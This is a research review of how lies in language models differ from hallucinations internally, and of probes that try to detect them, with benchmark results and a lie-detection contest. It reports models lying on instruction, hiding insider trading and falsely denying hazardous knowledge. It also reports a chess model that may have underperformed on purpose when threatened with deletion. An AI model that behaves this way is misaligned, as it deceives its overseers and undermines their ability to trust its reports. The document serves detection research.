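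To follow a lie as it formed, the researchers converted the hidden states at each layer directly into word predictions. At the question mark, the later layers predicted the right answer, "Canberra". At the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, they predicted wrong cities such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and the model then answered "Melbourne". The opening table lists recall as undetermined for lies, but in this example the model strongly recalled the right answer before it lied.

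The researchers disabled parts of the network to find which ones lying depended on. When they set the feed-forward outputs at the formatting tokens to zero in the early and middle layers, the model often told the truth despite the instruction to lie. The same change had much less effect when the prompt asked for the truth. They also switched off attention heads one by one, each time choosing the head whose removal reduced lying most. With 12 of the 1,024 heads off, the lying rate fell to about the hallucination rate. The model evidently needs these heads to carry out an instruction to lie. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads also contribute to mistakes, because it used questions that the model rarely got wrong.

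Steering gives some evidence on that point. The researchers derived a direction from 200 pairs of prompts, each pair with one prompt asking for a lie and one asking for the truth. Pushing hidden states along this direction towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt still asked for lies. On the MMLU exam questions, where the model had no reason to lie, the same push changed accuracy from 61.3% to 59.7%. The paper counts wrong answers there as hallucinations, so the push that removed many lies did not reduce hallucinations overall. This suggests that the direction mainly represents the instruction to deceive, not truth. However, no push could correct a mistake if the model had never learned the answer.

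The paper also plots the hidden states of true answers, hallucinations and lies in two dimensions, and hallucinations are generally closer to true answers than lies are. But the prompts alone could produce this pattern, because every lie followed a prompt that asked for a lie, while true answers and hallucinations followed prompts that asked for correct answers.

### A direction that reverses under lying

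Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, made the closest comparison of lies and mistakes, mainly with the same Llama model. They asked it whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true. At each layer, they computed the direction from false statements to true ones under an ordinary prompt and under each of many prompts that told the model to lie. The honest and lying directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, began to separate around layer 9, and were nearly opposite by the late layers.

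For hallucinations, Yang and colleagues compared statements that the model judged correctly at least eight times out of ten with statements it judged wrongly at least that often. True and false statements separated less well in the second group, and the direction did not rotate in the same steady way. They conclude that a lie transforms a fact the model has already represented, whereas a hallucination reflects unstable or incomplete knowledge.

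Their statistics support this contrast only partly. They measured rotation as the largest fall in cosine from an early layer to a late one, which can be at most 2. They then shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times to see how often a fall that large would arise by chance:

| Comparison with the ordinary condition | Average fall in cosine | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
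| Describing a scene from another person's seat | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Honest mistakes | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The fall is smallest for honest mistakes, but it is still larger than chance would explain. The fall for agreeing with a mistaken user could be due to chance. Rotation is not specific to deception, because it also appears in the second row, which involves no falsehood, only whether an object is on the left or the right. Rotation would be expected if the late layers represent the coming answer, because a lying model says "False" to true statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found the same ambiguity at the last layer of a model trained to lie.

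The weak separation for mistakes is more informative. If the model encoded these false statements as true just as strongly as it encodes facts it has learned, true and false statements should separate well, but in reverse order. Many of the errors were therefore probably closer to guesses than to confident mistakes, even though the model repeated them. It may consistently produce an answer that it represents only weakly.

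Yang and colleagues also looked at cases where the model ignored the instruction to lie and told the truth. These cases grouped with the successful lies along the direction that separates honest from lying runs, so that direction depends on the instruction rather than the answer. The attention heads with the largest effect on lying were in layers 13 to 15. *Can LLMs Lie?* also found influential heads in layers 13 and 15 of this model, so the two studies roughly agree on where the instruction takes effect.

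### An early lie probe that flagged invented answers

An earlier informal experiment, posted on a forum, tested a lie probe on something close to hallucinations. It used a linear probe trained on Mistral 7B with honest and dishonest instructions, and compared 143 ordinary questions with 143 unanswerable ones. For example, "What are the primary ingredients in a Caesar Salad?" was paired with a question about a "Grinmoss Potion", which doesn't exist. The model invented answers to many of the unanswerable questions, and the probe generally scored these answers as dishonest. The gap in scores between ordinary and unanswerable questions was smaller when the fiction was less obvious, as in a question about who wrote a book that doesn't exist.

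The probe also flagged requested fiction, correct computer code and correct arithmetic, so this result may not be evidence of a signal specific to lies and wrong guesses. It reacted more strongly to a sum about "10 qubiots" than to the same sum about 10 dollars. The author suggested that the probe detected any text produced without retrieving a stored fact, which corresponds to the recall row of the opening table. Adding fiction to the training data as a second kind of honest text stopped the false alarms on fiction but not those on code and reasoning.

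Uncertainty about the next word is a less likely explanation, because Kumar later found that it barely affected lie probes in other models. The forum probe was only one detector on one model, but its errors show why catching hallucinations is weak evidence that a probe detects falsehood.

### Lies about what the model knows

Most of the lies discussed so far contradict a fact about the world. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) also contains lies that models tell about themselves. It has 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, in seven datasets. As usual in lie research, a reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives consistently when asked several times without pressure to lie, so a confident mistake doesn't count.

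In the hardest dataset, the model sees a hazardous question with four possible answers and must say only whether it knows which is right. The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows, and honest if it doesn't know. Readers can't tell which it is from the transcript or by fact-checking the reply, because the claim is about the model's own knowledge.

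Wording creates another problem, as Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, show. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A detector that simply flags every denial has an AUROC of

½ × (1 + 125/139 − 135/2,000) = 0.916

without any information about what the model knows. A detector that treats denials as honest and claims of knowledge as lies has an AUROC of 0.084. The benchmark's own probe, which learned from honest and dishonest instructions, scores 0.12, so it may largely be doing the second. A probe trained in the same way at layer 40 instead of layer 20 scores 0.936. Yet it catches none of the lies when the cut-off allows it to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

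### A direction for knowing the answer

Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect these lies by finding a signal of knowledge in the model's hidden states. They had Anthropic's Claude write 60 general questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, about unrecorded details of real places. They put each question into the benchmark's template and added a scripted reply such as "I do not know the answer." To get the knowledge direction, they averaged the hidden states over the reply for each group, then subtracted the unanswerable average from the answerable one. Both groups have the same replies, so the wording of the replies cannot separate them. But the questions differ, and a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time.

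They built a separate persona direction from role-play. The model played 12 deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and an expert pretending to be a novice, and 13 honest ones, such as a fact checker and a real novice. The persona direction is the difference between the two groups' averages. They used no labeled lies from the benchmark to build either direction.

The table gives AUROCs at layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B. The instruction probe is the layer-40 probe described above. For the last column, the researchers put the two directions' scores on a common scale and added them.

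| Kind of lie | Instruction probe | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.972 | 0.912 | 0.641 | 0.865 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.675 | 0.712 | 0.830 | 0.820 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.909 |
| Hiding insider trading | 0.338 | 0.980 | 0.881 | 0.975 |
| Lying on instruction | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.906 | 0.962 |
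| Average | 0.778 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.906 |

The persona direction does well on average, but on denials of hazardous knowledge it mostly tracks the wording of the reply. To control for this, Al Zami and colleagues compared only lies and honest replies that used the same words. They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies. Random directions can do fairly well because the questions still differ, so a useful direction should beat nearly all of them.

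| Model | Lies, honest replies | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Score that 2.5% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78, 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494, 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435, 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34, 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

For Gemma, the replies shared only their opening sentence. The knowledge direction clearly beats the random directions in Llama and Mistral, barely beats them in Qwen, and does not beat them in Gemma, where there were few lies to test. In Llama, the instruction probe scores 0.779 on the same replies, which is not significantly different from the knowledge direction's score. These results are some evidence of a knowledge signal, but they don't show that only this method can find it.

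A second test used models fine-tuned to know the user's gender and deny it. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 in Llama, just above the random cut-off of 0.824, but only 0.440 in Mistral. In Gemma, it ranked instructed lies backwards, with an AUROC of 0.277. In Llama, it scored 0.865 on all denials of hazardous knowledge, but this result depended on wording, since the score fell to 0.349 when the researchers removed the part of the direction that distinguishes denials from assertions.

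### Why the same signal can mean opposite things

The scripted reply is false after every answerable question and true after every unanswerable one. The knowledge direction could therefore represent either whether the model knows the answer or whether the reply is false. Scripting "I know the answer" after the same questions would distinguish these two possibilities, because it would reverse which replies are true without changing what the model knows.

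A small steering test suggests that the direction represents knowledge rather than lying. When Al Zami and colleagues subtracted the direction from the hidden states, the model denied knowing the answers to 70% of hazardous questions, up from 5%, although it still gave those answers when asked for them. If the direction represented lying, subtracting it should have made the model more honest. The researchers call this test only suggestive, and their results on instructed lies don't fit the knowledge explanation well. A model presumably knows the answers to the instructed-lie questions whether or not it lies, so a direction that represented only knowledge should not reach an AUROC of 0.906 on Llama.

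If the direction tracks knowledge, it belongs mainly in the recall row of the opening table, together with the signal that best explains hallucination probes. But strong recall suggests a lie when the model says "I don't know", while a specific answer suggests a hallucination when recall is weak. A fixed probe that treated strong recall as a sign of dishonesty would catch false claims of ignorance, but it would miss wrong guesses and flag correct answers.

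This may explain one of the direction's failures. On a model fine-tuned to invent citations, its AUROC was 0.239, so it mostly ranked the lies as more honest than the honest replies. A model that makes up a citation has no real one to recall, so its knowledge score should be low. That test contained only 30 lies, and the researchers don't establish the cause.

A probe that reads this signal could therefore catch false denials and still miss confident mistakes, as other probes that read recall do.

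### How much an outside model can infer

Detecting false denials may not require the hidden states of the model that made them. EleutherAI, a research group, tested this after competing in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest in July 2026. They asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one."

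Three other language models, asked to judge whether the reply was a lie, had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A simpler test, checking whether the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question itself, separated the lies from the honest denials better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from overlapping text, so if one can answer a question, another usually can too. When EleutherAI compared only questions on which Qwen had the same result, the judges' performance was indistinguishable from chance.

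The questions and models differ from those of Al Zami and colleagues, so 0.82 is not directly comparable to their 0.793. Still, a probe for false denials should have to beat this baseline before its success counts as evidence of private knowledge in the hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues similarly found, for hallucinations, that another model's states often predicted a model's success as well as the model's own states did.

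Confident mistakes can also make it unclear what counts as a lie in EleutherAI's labels. A model counts as not knowing an answer if it always gets the question wrong. But a model that gives the same wrong answer five times may believe it. If so, saying "I don't know" would be a lie under the contest's definition, which came from Liars' Bench, because it contradicts what the model believes.

### What the contest rewarded

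EleutherAI's main entry in the contest worked much like a fact-checker. A judge model answered the question itself, listed the claims in the suspect's reply, and then decided whether the reply was deceptive. Its instructions were to count a reply as deceptive if any claim was confident but false, which covers confident honest mistakes as well as lies. The method still reached an average AUROC of 0.926 on the validation data, so confusing mistakes with lies seems to have lowered its score very little there.

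A second version added the suspect model's verdict on its own conversation, framed as an audit of a third party, and reached 0.945. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winning entry on the final hidden-state track also relied on the suspect's own judgement. These results fit the self-judgement row, because a model that has lied can reject its reply when asked to judge it from outside the conversation. They don't show that a correctness probe would also reject the reply, although Lu found that such probes mostly followed self-judgement in conflict cases.

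Linear probes transferred badly. EleutherAI tested five fixed probes on a wide range of deception datasets, and each probe rated honest replies as significantly more deceptive than deceptive ones on at least one dataset it had not been trained on. Al Zami and colleagues' combined detector averaged 0.657 on the eight contest datasets they could test, which would have placed it 16th of 30. Their ordinary instruction probe averaged 0.784, which would have placed it fifth.

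### When researchers cannot tell a lie from a mistake

Light fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters, has not solved the transfer problem either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used it to train Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied in a conversation. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but the AUROC on other kinds was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. Training on denials of one ability helped the models detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned features of each setting rather than a property common to all lies.

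Some of the labels may also have been wrong. Hopkins and colleagues first labeled lies much as Liars' Bench does, by comparing a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with the correct answers available and instructions not to count honest mistakes as lies. Many of the original errors came from tests of whether a model would give in to a user's opinion. An unsure model may change its answer at random when asked again, and the researchers had first labeled such changes as lies whenever the new answer matched the user's view.

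In another test, researchers used a system prompt to threaten a chess-playing model with deletion if its rating rose too high. The model chose the worse of two moves. It may have been trying to lose, or it may have misread the board. Distinguishing these requires knowing how the model judged the position, and an uncertain model may have no stable judgement to measure.
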